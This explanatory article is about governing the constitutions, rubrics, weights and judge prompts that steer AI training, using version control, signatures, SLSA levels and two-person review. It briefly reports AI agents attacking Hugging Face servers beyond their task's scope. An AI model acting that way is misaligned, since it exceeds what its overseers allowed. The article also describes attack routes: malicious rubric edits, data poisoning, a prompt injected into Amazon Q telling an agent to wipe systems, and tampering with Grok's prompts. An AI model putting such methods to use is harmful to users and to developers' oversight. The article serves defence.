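# Change control and two-person review for constitutions, rubrics and judge prompts in AI training

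## How a written instruction becomes trained behavior

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, in two broad stages. A model first learns to predict text from a vast collection of documents. It then learns which answers its developer wants, largely through feedback on answers it has written. People used to supply nearly all of that feedback, but other language models now supply much of it by following written instructions, such as statements of values, lists of scoring criteria, and prompts that set out how to compare two answers. Change control and two-person review are procedures long used in software engineering to decide who may edit a text, who else must approve the edit, and what record to keep. The argument for applying them to these instructions is that a short edit can change many thousands of pieces of feedback, and a model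 trained on that feedback keeps what it learned even after someone restores the old wording.

### The texts that steer feedback

The name *prompt and principle files* covers constitutions, rubrics, judge prompts and the templates that assemble them. A *constitution* states the values and behavior that a developer wants a model to have, and the developer uses it in training the model. An invented line from one:

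> The assistant is honest about the limits of what it knows, even where a confident answer would please the user more.

A *rubric* turns such aims into criteria for scoring or comparing answers. Again invented:

> 1. The answer is correct (0–3 points).
> 2. The answer tells the user which parts are uncertain (0–2 points).
> 3. The answer is no longer than the question needs (0–1 point).

A *judge* is a language model that does the scoring, and a *judge prompt* is the full instruction it receives, rubric included:

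> Below are a user's question and two answers, A and B. Score both answers on each criterion, add up the points, and reply with the letter of the better answer only. (Here the template inserts the rubric, two worked examples, the question and the answers.)

*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) defines a judge as a function of the samples under evaluation and a context, which includes instructions, criteria, examples and prompt templates. Changing an example or rearranging a template can therefore change a verdict, just as changing a criterion can. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) adds formatting and the required form of the output to the things that can affect a score.

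Constitutions and rubrics are not sharply distinct. Shan and Shao treat them as the same object at different levels of generality: a constitution applies before anyone has seen a particular question, while a rubric may apply to one subject area or even a single question. Rubrics also differ in how they score. The invented example above gives points on a scale, while *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "atomic rubric" for one with only yes-or-no items, such as "Does the answer name at least one thing that is uncertain?" According to the same survey, rubrics served mainly to evaluate finished models until about 2023, and since then developers have increasingly used them to produce the training signal. As a result, an edit to a rubric can now change the model as well as its evaluation results.

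Many rubrics also contain numbers. In the form that Shan and Shao give, the reward for an answer *y* to a question *x* is a weighted sum,

r(x, y) = w₁·s(c₁, x, y) + w₂·s(c₂, x, y) + … + w_K·s(c_K, x, y),

where each *c* is a criterion, *s* the judge's score on it and *w* its weight. The weights belong among the prompt and principle files too, since changing a 1 to a 3 can matter more than rewriting a paragraph.

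### One comparison, from rubric to weights

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method from which current practice developed. In reinforcement learning, a model's outputs are scored, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), the scores come from another model's judgments.

The Anthropic team first had a model criticize and revise its own answers under written principles, then trained it on the revisions. The resulting model became the *policy*, the model in training, and wrote two answers to each of many prompts designed to draw out harmful replies. A judge received the conversation, one principle drawn at random from a list of 16, and the two answers, labeled (A) and (B). Under one of these principles, the judge had to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would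 more likely say". The probabilities it gave to the two options became a *preference label*, a record of which answer it preferred. The dataset held 182,831 of these labels on harmlessness and 135,296 comparisons in which people had judged helpfulness.

The team used this dataset to train a preference model, a network that gives any single answer a score. Such a model usually calculates the probability that answer y₁ beats answer y₂ as 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are their scores. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The policy then writes new answers, the preference model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior, to make high-scoring answers more likely. Most versions subtract a penalty from the score for moving too far from the starting model.

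Some methods use fewer steps. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) skipped the preference model and used a judge's verdict on each answer as the reward. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) had a model write several candidate answers to each prompt, then trained the model to imitate the one with the highest rubric score.

For the step at which an edit takes hold, Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, supply a compact notation:

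label = J(x, y₁, y₂ | R)

Here *x* is the user's question, y₁ and y₂ are the two answers, *J* is the judge with fixed weights, and *R* is the rubric. The edits at issue change only *R*, so a different label comes from the new wording, apart from any inconsistency in the judge's output on identical inputs.

Take the second criterion of the invented rubric, "The answer tells the user which parts are uncertain", and suppose a colleague adds the words "where the uncertainty is serious". The change is easy to defend, since chatbots do hedge over trifles. A user has asked how long an opened jar of pesto keeps. The policy's first answer is "Five days in the fridge." Its second is "About five days in the fridge, though brands differ, so check the label." The judge might score them like this:

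| Criterion | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 3 | 3 |
| Uncertainty, old wording | 0 | 2 |
| Uncertainty, new wording | 0 | 0 |
| Brevity | 1 | 0 |
| **Total, old wording** | **4** | **5** |
| **Total, new wording** | **4** | **3** |

The second answer wins under the old wording and loses under the new. Such a reversal is a *verdict flip*. One flip barely changes the policy, but if plain answers beat qualified ones in thousands of comparisons, the policy gradually learns to leave qualifications out, and it may do so on topics other than pesto.

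### How far one line reaches

Suppose the developer runs the judge over one million comparisons and the added words flip 2% of them. That one-line edit has changed 20,000 labels. The changes may also be concentrated in one part of the data. If questions with some real uncertainty make up 4% of the data, or 40,000 comparisons, and every flip falls among them, half the labels in that group have reversed. Flips in both directions partly cancel out in training, but flips that all favor the plainer answer add up. Some flips may be corrections, which are the reason people edit rubrics.

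In the original work, which used 16 principles and 182,831 labels, each principle governed about 11,400 comparisons. Bai and colleagues had chosen the principles in what they called a fairly ad hoc way, and noted in a footnote that since so little information was involved, "it's worth studying these bits carefully". They also rewrote some principles to stop the judge from favoring over-reactive or accusatory answers. From reading samples, they reported that the policy's behavior seemed to improve, but they gave no measurement.

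Later experiments provide firmer evidence. Khursheed and colleagues gave gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, a constitution of five rules, one of which listed six cheeses to like (including mild cheddar) and six to dislike (including Stilton). The original model rarely chose the cheeses it was supposed to like. It almost always did after it was trained on synthetic documents about the constitution and on example answers, and went through 60 steps of reinforcement learning under a judge. The preference is a good marker of the training's effect because it is arbitrary and the model did not have it before. The reasons given in the constitution also affected how models explained their choices. When asked why it had picked a cheese, a model trained on rules that had no purpose beyond being assigned cited its constitution, while a model whose rules rested on loyalty to America cited American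 industry.

Gaebler and colleagues changed the weights on rubric items without changing their wording. They had Claude Opus 4.7 turn Anthropic's constitution for Claude into 329 rubric items, of which they used 89, and estimated a starting weight for each from AI rankings of answers. They then raised the weight on conservative argument and lowered the weight on liberal argument by the same amount. After training, three different models moved toward conservative positions, both on political topics included in the training and on topics left out of it. The direction was predictable, but the team had built each item to isolate a single behavior, which a sentence of ordinary prose seldom does. Ding and colleagues found that when an edited rubric shifted the judge, the shift carried over into policies trained on the judge's labels.

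Developers now rely on such texts more than they did in 2022. Anthropic published a new version of its constitution in January 2026. It uses the constitution at various stages of training, and Claude uses it to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses. OpenAI trains its models toward the Model Spec, its public account of intended behavior, and evaluates them against it, according to the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). McMullan and Frazier (2026) observe in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* that these documents inform data generation, training and evaluation, so an edit affects all three.

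### Why restoring the old text is not enough

Many prompts are not used in training. A deployment prompt, often called a system prompt, is text that a finished model receives with each conversation. If someone damages a line in it and a colleague later restores the line, new conversations use the original instruction again. Any harm done in the meantime may last, but the model itself has not changed.

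With a rubric, the same repair fixes only future labels. The old labels remain in the dataset, the preference model fitted to them scores responses as before, and a policy that has already been trained keeps its weights. That policy can act on what it learned without the text in its context. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, reports that Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long document about its values that was not in its system prompt, and that Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed the company had used the document in training.

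A developer also can't count on overriding a trained habit by adding text at deployment. Khursheed and colleagues took models that had learned their constitution, including its harm rule, and gave them further reinforcement learning that rewarded harmful answers to requests rewritten as math problems. The models gave harmful answers to at most 1.4% of such requests before this training and 60% halfway through it. The researchers then tried putting the constitution back into the instructions and, in a separate test, beginning the model's reasoning with a reminder of it. Neither measure brought the rate close to its earlier level. The experiment shows that prompt text can fail to override a trained habit, but it offers little evidence about how deep a subtle rubric edit would go, because the reward was deliberately extreme and the model was small by current standards. In the same experiments,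 later training often wore away a preference for American companies that the constitution had taught but left the cheese preference mostly intact, though nobody had chosen which would last.

Software engineers use the term "configuration" for text that is not program code but still determines what a program does, such as a list of permitted users or the limit on how long a server waits for a reply. Careful firms control configuration files as strictly as code, because a wrong value can do as much damage as a wrong instruction. Prompt and principle files are configuration too, but when they are used in training, their effects remain after the files are changed. Quickly restoring the previous version is a large part of the protection for a deployment prompt, but it does not undo training on a faulty rubric, so most of the protection for a rubric has to come before training starts.

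A slow approval procedure loses some of the speed gained by using written principles. Bai and colleagues used such principles partly to iterate faster, since a developer who changes the objective no longer needs to collect new human labels.

### Who might make a harmful edit

McMullan and Frazier point out that people can change a plain-English document without consulting a technical expert. They are concerned with legislators, but the same is true inside a company, where five kinds of editor need attention.

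An honest colleague makes a considered change and explains it, but is wrong about what the model will learn from it. The addition about serious uncertainty is an example. A careless colleague deletes a "not", pastes in last month's version, or leaves a temporary test line in the file. A malicious insider has the access to try to change the model's behavior, and will probably choose wording that looks like an honest improvement. Someone with a stolen account has the same access but knows less about what would look normal.

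The fifth editor is an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own and has permission to write to the files. Models already draft these texts. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the rubric items for Gaebler and colleagues, and Khursheed and colleagues used AI assistants to draft and edit their constitutions. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists several Claude models among its contributors. Ding and colleagues also allow for the editor to be an automated optimization procedure, which keeps whatever wording scores best on a small sample and can do harm without any bad intent. An agent may also go beyond its task. Khursheed and colleagues cite an incident in which OpenAI agents attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, even though the agents had noted in their reasoning that this was out of scope.

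### Change control, code review and the two-person rule

*Change control* is a procedure for proposing, recording, reviewing and approving every change, with a way to reverse it. Under strict change control, no edit reaches the training run without going through this procedure. The procedure also produces *provenance*, a tamper-resistant record of where a file or model came from, who changed it and under which checks. OpenAI describes something close to this for its Model Spec. Anyone at the company can propose a change, and a broad group from different departments approves the final updates. The company also calls the Spec "an interface, not an implementation", meaning that it describes the behavior wanted but not how training produces it. The rubrics and judge prompts used for scoring are therefore separate from the Spec, and an edit to one of them could change a model while the Spec stayed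 the same.

In *code review*, someone other than the author reads a proposed change before it takes effect. The reviewer sees the old and new lines side by side, asks questions, and accepts the change or sends it back. Unless the review is enforced, a hurried author with enough access can skip it.

Under the *two-person rule*, no one can put a change into effect alone, whatever their seniority, because the system will not accept it without a second approval. Someone who steals an account now needs a second one, and a malicious insider needs an accomplice or an inattentive reviewer. The reviewer also has a fair chance of catching a slip such as a missing "not". The rule helps least when an honest colleague misjudges what a new sentence will teach the model, because the reviewer may well make the same mistake.

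## Listing the files and recording which version trained which model

Two-person approval protects only the files it covers. If a developer requires it for changes to the constitution but keeps the judge's worked examples in a shared spreadsheet, anyone who can edit the spreadsheet can change the labels without a second person's approval. So the first step is to list everything that can affect a label or a reward.

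### Finding the texts

It's safer to build this list from what the judge receives than from the documents people remember writing. An engineer prints the full input of some real judge calls from a recent training run and traces every sentence and number to its source.

A single judge rating can depend on text and settings kept in many places. OpenAI says it tests models against its Model Spec by giving a judge the Spec, the conversation with the model's response, and a rubric for that case. The judge returns a score from 1 to 7 with its reasons. OpenAI collects five scores, takes the median, and converts it into a yes-or-no rating. This is an evaluation, but a judge used in training could work the same way. Rewording the rubric, moving the pass mark, or taking one score instead of five could each change the result. People who think of the rubric only as text can easily miss the pass mark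 and the number of scores.

| Item | Where it may sit | A small change that matters |
|---|---|---|
| Template | Program code | The stronger model's answer always appears first |
| Worked examples | Spreadsheet or database | One example now rewards a confident guess |
| Weights between criteria | Settings file | Brevity counts for 3 points instead of 1 |
| Judge's general instructions | Settings of the service that runs the judge | The judge now favors a formal tone |
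| Prompt that writes rubrics | A researcher's notebook | New rubrics stop mentioning uncertainty |

The last row needs particular care. A developer that wants a separate rubric for each of 200,000 questions will have a model write them, and nobody will read them all. The generating prompt is short enough to review, and one line in it, such as "keep the criteria brief", could cause tens of thousands of rubrics to omit criteria about uncertainty. The prompt therefore needs the same control as a constitution. So does the choice of model, since another model may write different rubrics from the same prompt. The developer should also store the finished rubrics, because running the generator again may not reproduce them.

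People should then read a random sample. If a fraction *p* of the rubrics is faulty, a sample of *n* contains at least one faulty rubric with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including a faulty rubric if one in 100 is faulty, but only a 26% chance if one in 1,000 is. Even at one in 1,000, 200 of the 200,000 rubrics would be faulty. Taking extra samples from sensitive subjects helps if the faults cluster there.

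Sampling can't replace control of the generating prompt, because rare items can matter and sampling can miss them. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden behavior in models of up to 13 billion parameters. They argue that sampling becomes less likely to find such material as datasets grow. The experiment concerned training documents, so little can be inferred about rubrics from the figure of 250, but the sampling problem is the same.

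### Version control and invisible characters

The listed texts then go into a *version control system*, such as Git, which stores every saved state of a set of files along with its author and time. Each saved state is a *revision*, and the store that holds them is a *repository*. Any text kept in a database or a settings page should move into files in the repository, and the training program should read it from there. Otherwise the judge could be using a different text from the one in the repository.

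Two texts can look identical on screen and still differ. The letter "é" can be one character or an "e" followed by a separate accent. A zero-width space takes up no room, and the Cyrillic "а" looks like the Latin "a". A language model may treat such variants as different input. AWS (2025), Amazon's cloud-computing business, warned that attackers could also use invisible characters to disguise commands in its AI coding tools.

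The repository should therefore *normalize* each file on submission, before review, by converting it to one standard form. At the same point, it should either display any remaining invisible characters as visible codes or reject the file. If a program cleans the text later, while assembling the prompt, the judge receives text that differs from what the reviewer approved.

### Hashes

A *hash* is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces 64 characters whether the file holds one line or a whole book. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) gives this one for a piece of software:

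> 47f7840ecab6312d2733e1274c513050405886c70f2037fb2f1e9099872b0464

The same file always gives the same hash, and adding a single comma gives a completely different one. The method is also designed to make it impractical to construct a second file that matches a given hash. Two people can therefore check that they have the same rubric by comparing their 64-character hashes. A matching hash is not evidence that the file is harmless, and the hash above belongs to a release that contained malicious code.

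The developer should hash the assembled prompt as well as the source files, because the judge sees only the assembled prompt. A template might cut off the last criterion to stay within a length limit, or insert last month's examples, and every source file would still match its approved hash. Each comparison has a new question and new answers, so the program replaces them with fixed markers before hashing the prompt.

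Some methods produce several assembled prompts. The original Constitutional AI work would have had 16 of these hashes, one for each principle. Storing the matching hash beside each label takes little space and lets someone find every label made with a particular principle.

### Refusing text that nobody has approved

A *digital signature* ties an approval to an exact text. The approver uses a secret *private key* to sign a statement such as "I approve the prompt with this hash for judging helpfulness." Anyone with the matching *public key* can check that the statement was signed with the private key. If someone alters the prompt, its hash no longer matches the one in the statement. A valid signature doesn't show that the key's owner read the prompt, or that the key hadn't been stolen.

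When a training job starts, it should assemble the prompt, calculate its hash, look for a signed approval of that hash, and check the signature against a list of permitted approvers. If any step fails, the job stops. The job must check the text it has loaded, because someone could change a file between an earlier check and the start of the run. A long run that reloads its prompts has to repeat the check each time. The list of approvers needs even stricter protection than the rubrics, since anyone who can add a key to it can approve anything. Researchers still have to try out unapproved wording, and the system can allow this in small experiments if it marks the resulting models and the release system rejects anything with that mark.

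Such a check might have stopped a July 2025 incident involving Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant. According to the AWS bulletin, a build configuration file for the assistant's extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code contained a GitHub access token with inappropriate permissions. An attacker used the token to put malicious code into the extension's repository, and the release process automatically included the code in version 1.84.0. A syntax error kept the code from running. AWS replaced the credentials, removed the code and released version 1.85.0. It also told customers to remove 1.84.0, since the malicious code was still present in existing installations.

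The AWS bulletin mentions only "malicious code", but other accounts indicate that the insertion included a prompt. The Vulners vulnerability database entry, *CVE-2025-8217 Inert Malicious script injected into Amazon Q Developer Visual Studio Code*, describes code designed to call Amazon Q's command-line tool when the extension starts. Particle News, a news aggregator, describes a natural-language instruction to wipe the user's system and dates its insertion to July 13, ten days before AWS publicly acknowledged it. Most likely, a few lines of code would have passed a destructive prompt to an AI agent.

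Requiring a person to sign the exact text of the release would have blocked the attack, provided the attacker's token could not also produce signatures. A build system that signs whatever it finds in the repository would have signed the malicious text too. Amazon's customers were also lucky that the attacker made a syntax error. A malicious line added to a rubric could work without correct syntax, because a judge can follow a clumsy English sentence.

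### What the SLSA levels would mean for a rubric

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a set of industry-agreed guidelines that gives software companies a common scale for how well they protect their files from tampering. Version 1.2, announced in November 2025, added a Source track covering how people write, review and manage source code. The requirements in SLSA's *Source* apply to files in a repository, so a company can apply them to a rubric much as it would to a program.

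| Level | Main requirement | For a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The organization keeps its files under version control. | A training run can name the exact revision it used instead of "the current rubric". |
| 2 | The system preserves the full history and issues tamper-resistant evidence of who made each change, when, and under which controls. | An insider can't add a line, train on it, and then erase it from the history. |
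| 3 | The system enforces the organization's own technical controls on protected versions. | A rubric can't reach the version used for training unless it passes, say, the check for invisible characters. |

SLSA Level 4 adds a second person's approval. Moving from Level 1 to Level 2 matters most for investigating a harmful edit, because with version control alone, someone with enough access may be able to rewrite the history. Even at the higher levels, SLSA allows an organization to remove content from the history, but only to meet legal or privacy requirements. It recommends that removal require an administrator and at least one other trusted person.

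Under SLSA's continuity rules, a control counts only from the revision at which it began. If someone switches it off, even for a day, the count starts again at a later revision. SLSA also doesn't cover revisions made before an organization adopted it. If a team wrote a rubric in 2024 and moves it into a controlled repository in 2026, SLSA provides no assurance for the old lines. Later reviewers will mostly look at changes, so someone should read the whole file on the day it moves.

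SLSA recommends explicit evidence about each file, which a program can check automatically. It advises against inferring safety from a configuration, because such configurations are very hard to get right in practice. Under this advice, a training job would check signatures even if it read only from a well-protected repository.

SLSA aims to reduce the risk from insiders at an organization that one already trusts. It does not assess the quality of code, so a badly reasoned rubric can meet Level 3 as easily as a sound one. A file's level also does not cover its dependencies. A rubric's most important dependency is the judge, which may have flaws of its own. SLSA also does not address a producer who intends harm. It may help people discover malicious behavior in open-source software, where they can read the code, but it offers no solution for closed software. If a company's leaders wanted a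 model to favor their business partners, they could write the rubric, sign it and keep perfect records.

### The record of one training run

Nobody can look at a finished model's weights and read off which rubric trained it. Banerjee and Aarne make a similar point about poisoned training data, which becomes part of the model's learned behavior and leaves no obvious fingerprints. They call for tamper-proof logs and auditable records of which data a developer used and where it came from. For prompt and principle files, the record of one run might look like this, with invented values and shortened hashes:

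| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Run | 42, started March 9, 2026 |
| Starting model | Base-7, hash 51c0… |
| Constitution | Revision 31, hash a7e2… |
| Rubric, with weights | Revision 13, hash 3f9a… |
| Template | Revision 6, hash c418… |
| Worked examples | Revision 9, hash 90bd… |
| Assembled prompt | Hash e65d… |
| Judge | Judge-4, version of February 2, 2026, hash 1b7f… |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0, one verdict per comparison |
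| Labels | Set D8, 1,000,000 comparisons, hash d20c… |
| Approvers | M. Okafor and T. Lindqvist, signatures attached |
| Result | Checkpoint C42, hash 77ae… |

The judge's entry must name a fixed version, such as a specific *checkpoint* (a saved copy of a model's weights), because a name like "latest" may point to another model next week. If another company runs the judge, the developer can't hash its weights and has to rely on the dated version name the company supplies. *Temperature*, which controls how much randomness the judge uses in choosing its words, can change the verdict even when the judge and rubric stay the same. Some methods use the judge's verdict directly as the reward and may not store labels. In that case the record should list every text in use and the training step at which any of them changed.

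The training system should write the record itself, to a log that no one who edits rubrics can alter. This restriction should also apply to AI agents, because Banerjee and Aarne list both insiders and misaligned agents as likely attackers.

With such records, a developer can answer the question "Which models did this line train?" Take the words "where the uncertainty is serious", which a colleague added to the invented rubric about hedging. Suppose they entered in revision 13 and another colleague removed them in revision 14. The judge produced label set D7 under revision 12, D8 under revision 13 and D9 under revision 14. The company has since trained four models:

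| Run | Rubric in force | Labels used | Starting model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | Revision 12 | D7 | Base-7 | C41 |
| 42 | Revision 13 | D8 | Base-7 | C42 |
| 43 | Revision 14 | D8 and D9 | Base-7 | C43 |
| 44 | Revision 14 | D9 | C42 | C44 |

The version history shows that only revision 13 contains the line, and a search for runs under that revision finds only C42. But run 43 reused the D8 labels after the colleague had corrected the rubric, so the line helped train C43 too. Run 44 used only clean labels, but it started from C42 and may have inherited what C42 had learned. The line is therefore in the history of three of the four models, and an engineer who looked only at the rubric in force during each run would have found one. The list shows which models need checking if the company decides to undo the edit, but not how much the line changed each model.

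The search for relevant files has to go further if a model is trained on another model's output. Anthropic says that data Claude produces with its constitution can be used to train future versions of Claude. A line in the constitution could therefore influence a later model through that data, even if the line was removed before the later model's training began.

### Why a published text is not a training record

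Some developers publish their main documents in dated versions, so outsiders can see what has changed. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has a page for the October 27, 2025 version, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list further updates in December 2025 and August 2026. The latest major revision came on October 29, 2026, when OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a reorganization around five values and linked to a new dated copy.

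Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared that revision with the previous text and singled out one listed change. OpenAI had moved the principle "Control and communicate side effects" from root level, which users can't override, to user level, which they can. Mowshowitz regretted the change but reported that, according to Claude Opus, it made no practical difference given what users could already do.

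Outsiders can hold this kind of debate only because both versions are public, but they can't tell from either version which text a given model trained on. OpenAI says that it usually writes the Spec to describe behavior zero to three months ahead of the present, and that training may lag behind updates. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, quotes the company's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the October revision. A user of a model released that November can't tell from the Spec's date whether training used the October text, the August text or some of each. OpenAI also notes that its chart of compliance over time partly reflects measuring older models against newer policies, so an older model can lose points for breaking a rule that did not exist when OpenAI trained it.

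Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.5 on a version of Claude's constitution, which the model recited in late 2025, but did not publish the constitution until January 2026. The published text is more than 35,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, according to Willison. Its date does not establish that every line matches the version Opus 4.5 trained on, and a model's recitation from memory is not reliable enough to check it against.

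A developer could narrow this gap by publishing, with each model, the hashes of the texts named in its training record. Anyone could then check whether the public constitution matches the file named in the record. They would still have to trust the developer's claim that the training run used that file, unless an outside auditor could inspect both the signed record and the system that wrote it.

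## Requiring a second person's approval

A training record can name who approved each file, but a company still has to decide how many approvers it needs and who may be one. The two-person rule is best known for its use with nuclear weapons. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Instruction 91-104* (2013), the rule is meant to prevent anyone working alone from doing something incorrect or unauthorized to a nuclear weapon or its critical components, which covers honest mistakes as well as sabotage. In American missile silos, as The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule* explains, launching requires two keys, placed too far apart for one person to turn both in the time allowed. Many banks use a version of the rule to protect large sums of money and valuables, according to Knowledge (XXG), an online copy of Wikipedia.

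The equivalent for computer systems is *dual authorization*, which appears in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalog of protective measures from NIST, the US standards agency. An organization lists the components it wants to protect, and two qualified people must approve and carry out any change to them. Both are accountable for the result, and NIST expects them to have the skill to judge whether a change correctly implements something the organization has already approved.

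Reviewers of a rubric edit should decide separately whether its aim is right and whether its wording will achieve that aim. A team may agree that its chatbot should stop hedging over trivial points without knowing whether the words "where the uncertainty is serious" will have that effect. A reviewer who sees only the new words can't judge whether they will work, so the author should write down the aim next to the edit.

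### The conditions of Level 4

Source Level 4 of SLSA turns the two-person rule into conditions that a repository can enforce on *protected branches*. A branch is a line of development within a repository, and a protected branch accepts only changes that pass the organization's controls. The organization should protect the branch from which release training reads its rubrics.

Two or more *trusted persons* must agree to a change before it enters such a branch. A trusted person is a human whom the organization has authorized to propose and approve changes. Suppose Okafor, a trusted person, adds "where the uncertainty is serious" to the invented rubric. Only one other trusted person, such as Lindqvist, needs to approve the change. If a contractor who is not a trusted person writes the words, Okafor and Lindqvist must both approve them.

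Lindqvist's approval applies only to the text as reviewed. If Okafor later changes "serious" to "life-threatening", Lindqvist has to approve the rubric again. Otherwise, an author could get approval for a harmless draft and then add harmful words. GitHub, a widely used host for repositories, has a setting that cancels earlier approvals when the author submits more changes, but someone has to turn it on.

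An approval also applies to only one context, such as a particular branch of a repository. Moving fully reviewed text to another context requires another review, except in well-understood automatic steps such as creating a release branch. SLSA leaves the exact meaning of "context" to each project. For a rubric, the context should include the judge and the kind of question. A criterion that rewards short answers may suit questions about pesto but do harm on questions about drug doses, because the model may learn to leave out warnings.

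Reviewers must be able to see clearly what accepting the change would produce. For plain text, the system must show a readable diff between the old and new versions. For a judge prompt, the review page should also show the whole assembled prompt before and after the edit, because changing "examples_v8" to "examples_v9" in a template looks trivial but can replace every worked example the judge receives.

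Level 4 also lets an organization permanently exempt a *trusted robot* from review. A trusted robot is an automated program that the organization has authorized to act in explicitly defined situations. SLSA's examples are Dependabot, which proposes updates to the outside software that a project uses, and programs that move code between repositories. An exemption is reasonable for a program that copies approved rubrics into a backup repository, since matching hashes can confirm that it altered nothing. Exempting a program that rewrites criteria to raise a score would be a mistake.

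SLSA gives little guidance on what reviewers should look for, beyond recommending that they cover at least the security-relevant properties of the code. A reviewer could check a rubric for leaked passwords and invisible characters without considering what a model will learn from it, and still satisfy Level 4. A developer has to write its own instructions for reviewing what the model will learn.

### What the extra reader adds

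Level 4 counts a trusted author as one of the two people, so a malicious author or an attacker with one stolen account faces only one check.

Suppose, as an invented example, that each reviewer other than the author catches 30% of hidden harmful changes. Two reviewers who work independently miss a change only if both miss it, so together they catch 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51%. If the second reviewer sees the first approval and simply agrees, the rate stays at 30%, even though the record shows two approvals.

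| Who checks a malicious author's edit | Hidden changes caught |
|---|---|
| One reviewer | 30% |
| Two reviewers, the second always defers | 30% |
| Two reviewers, the second defers half the time | 40.5% |
| Two independent reviewers | 51% |

Reviewers can also miss the same changes without influencing each other. Suppose half of all hidden changes are clumsy and each reviewer catches 55% of them, while the other half are subtle and each reviewer catches only 5%. Each reviewer catches 30% overall. Two independent reviewers together catch about 45%, rather than the 51% predicted by multiplying their overall miss rates, and they catch fewer than 10% of the subtle changes. Any arrangement that relies on multiplying detection rates from real experiments should allow for this overlap.

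A company can reduce deference between reviewers with little effort. The review system can hide the first reviewer's verdict until the second has submitted one. It can also require each reviewer to write a sentence predicting how the edit will change the judge's choices, which is hard to do without reading the edit. Choosing reviewers from different teams may make them less likely to miss the same problems.

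A patient insider may split one harmful change into three edits. If reviewers catch each edit 30% of the time, the same rate as for the whole change, all three pass only 34% of the time. But each edit will look more innocent than the whole change, so reviewers may catch it less often. If the rate falls to 10% per edit, all three pass 73% of the time, slightly more often than the 70% for the undivided change. Reviewers should therefore sometimes compare the current file with the version from several months ago, as well as with last week's.

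None of these rates applies if the reviewer is an accomplice. NIST suggests that organizations consider rotating the approval duty among people to reduce the risk of collusion. If the author picks the reviewer, one accomplice is enough. If the system picks at random from eight people, the accomplice gets the edit one time in eight. The system must keep its first choice when an edit is resubmitted, or the author can withdraw and resubmit the edit until the system picks the accomplice.

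### Three changes to Grok's prompts

The best-documented failures of prompt review come from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In 2025, three changes to the instructions for Grok, its chatbot that answers questions on the social network X, caused public controversy.

In February 2025, users noticed a line in Grok's system prompt telling it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, said an employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" because they thought it would help (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). xAI removed the line after people pointed it out.

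One employee could change a live product's prompt alone, so no second approval was enforced. Babuschkin said the employee, who had come from OpenAI, hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", which suggests that asking a colleague was a custom newcomers were expected to learn. Babuschkin also argued that the system was working as it should because the prompts were open. Their openness did lead to a quick correction, but only after users had received the altered answers.

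The second change took effect on May 14 at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists questions about HBO's name changes, a baseball player's salary and a wrestling match. xAI said someone had made an unauthorized modification directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. This time the company had a review process for prompt changes, but it admitted that the process "was circumvented".

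VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces xAI's statement, in which the company promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review, and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team. VentureBeat noted that xAI did not explain who had changed the prompt or how the change had got past the approval process. An administrator may have switched off the review requirement, or the live service may have read its prompt from outside the repository. These faults need different repairs, but a signed approval that the service checks whenever it loads the prompt would cover both, provided the person changing the prompt could not also create the signature.

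An alert might have helped too. NIST recommends monitoring accounts for atypical use, including use at unusual times of day. Engineers sometimes work at 3 a.m., so the alert should bring in a second person rather than block the account.

The July failure had a different cause. At about 11 p.m. on July 7, xAI updated code that ran before Grok's replies, and the update restored old instructions that the company no longer meant to use. The next day Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that the update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. To find the cause, xAI's engineers ran *ablations*, experiments that remove one component at a time to see what it contributes. They traced the behavior to a few lines, including a description of Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically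 correct" and an instruction to reflect the tone of the post it was answering.

xAI's account leaves open whether a second person had approved the code update. An approval might not have helped if the reviewer saw only code, because the harmful sentences were already in the system and might not have appeared among the changed lines. The reviewer needed to see the complete prompt that the update would produce. A rule that old approvals do not carry over to a new context would also have required someone to read the revived instructions again.

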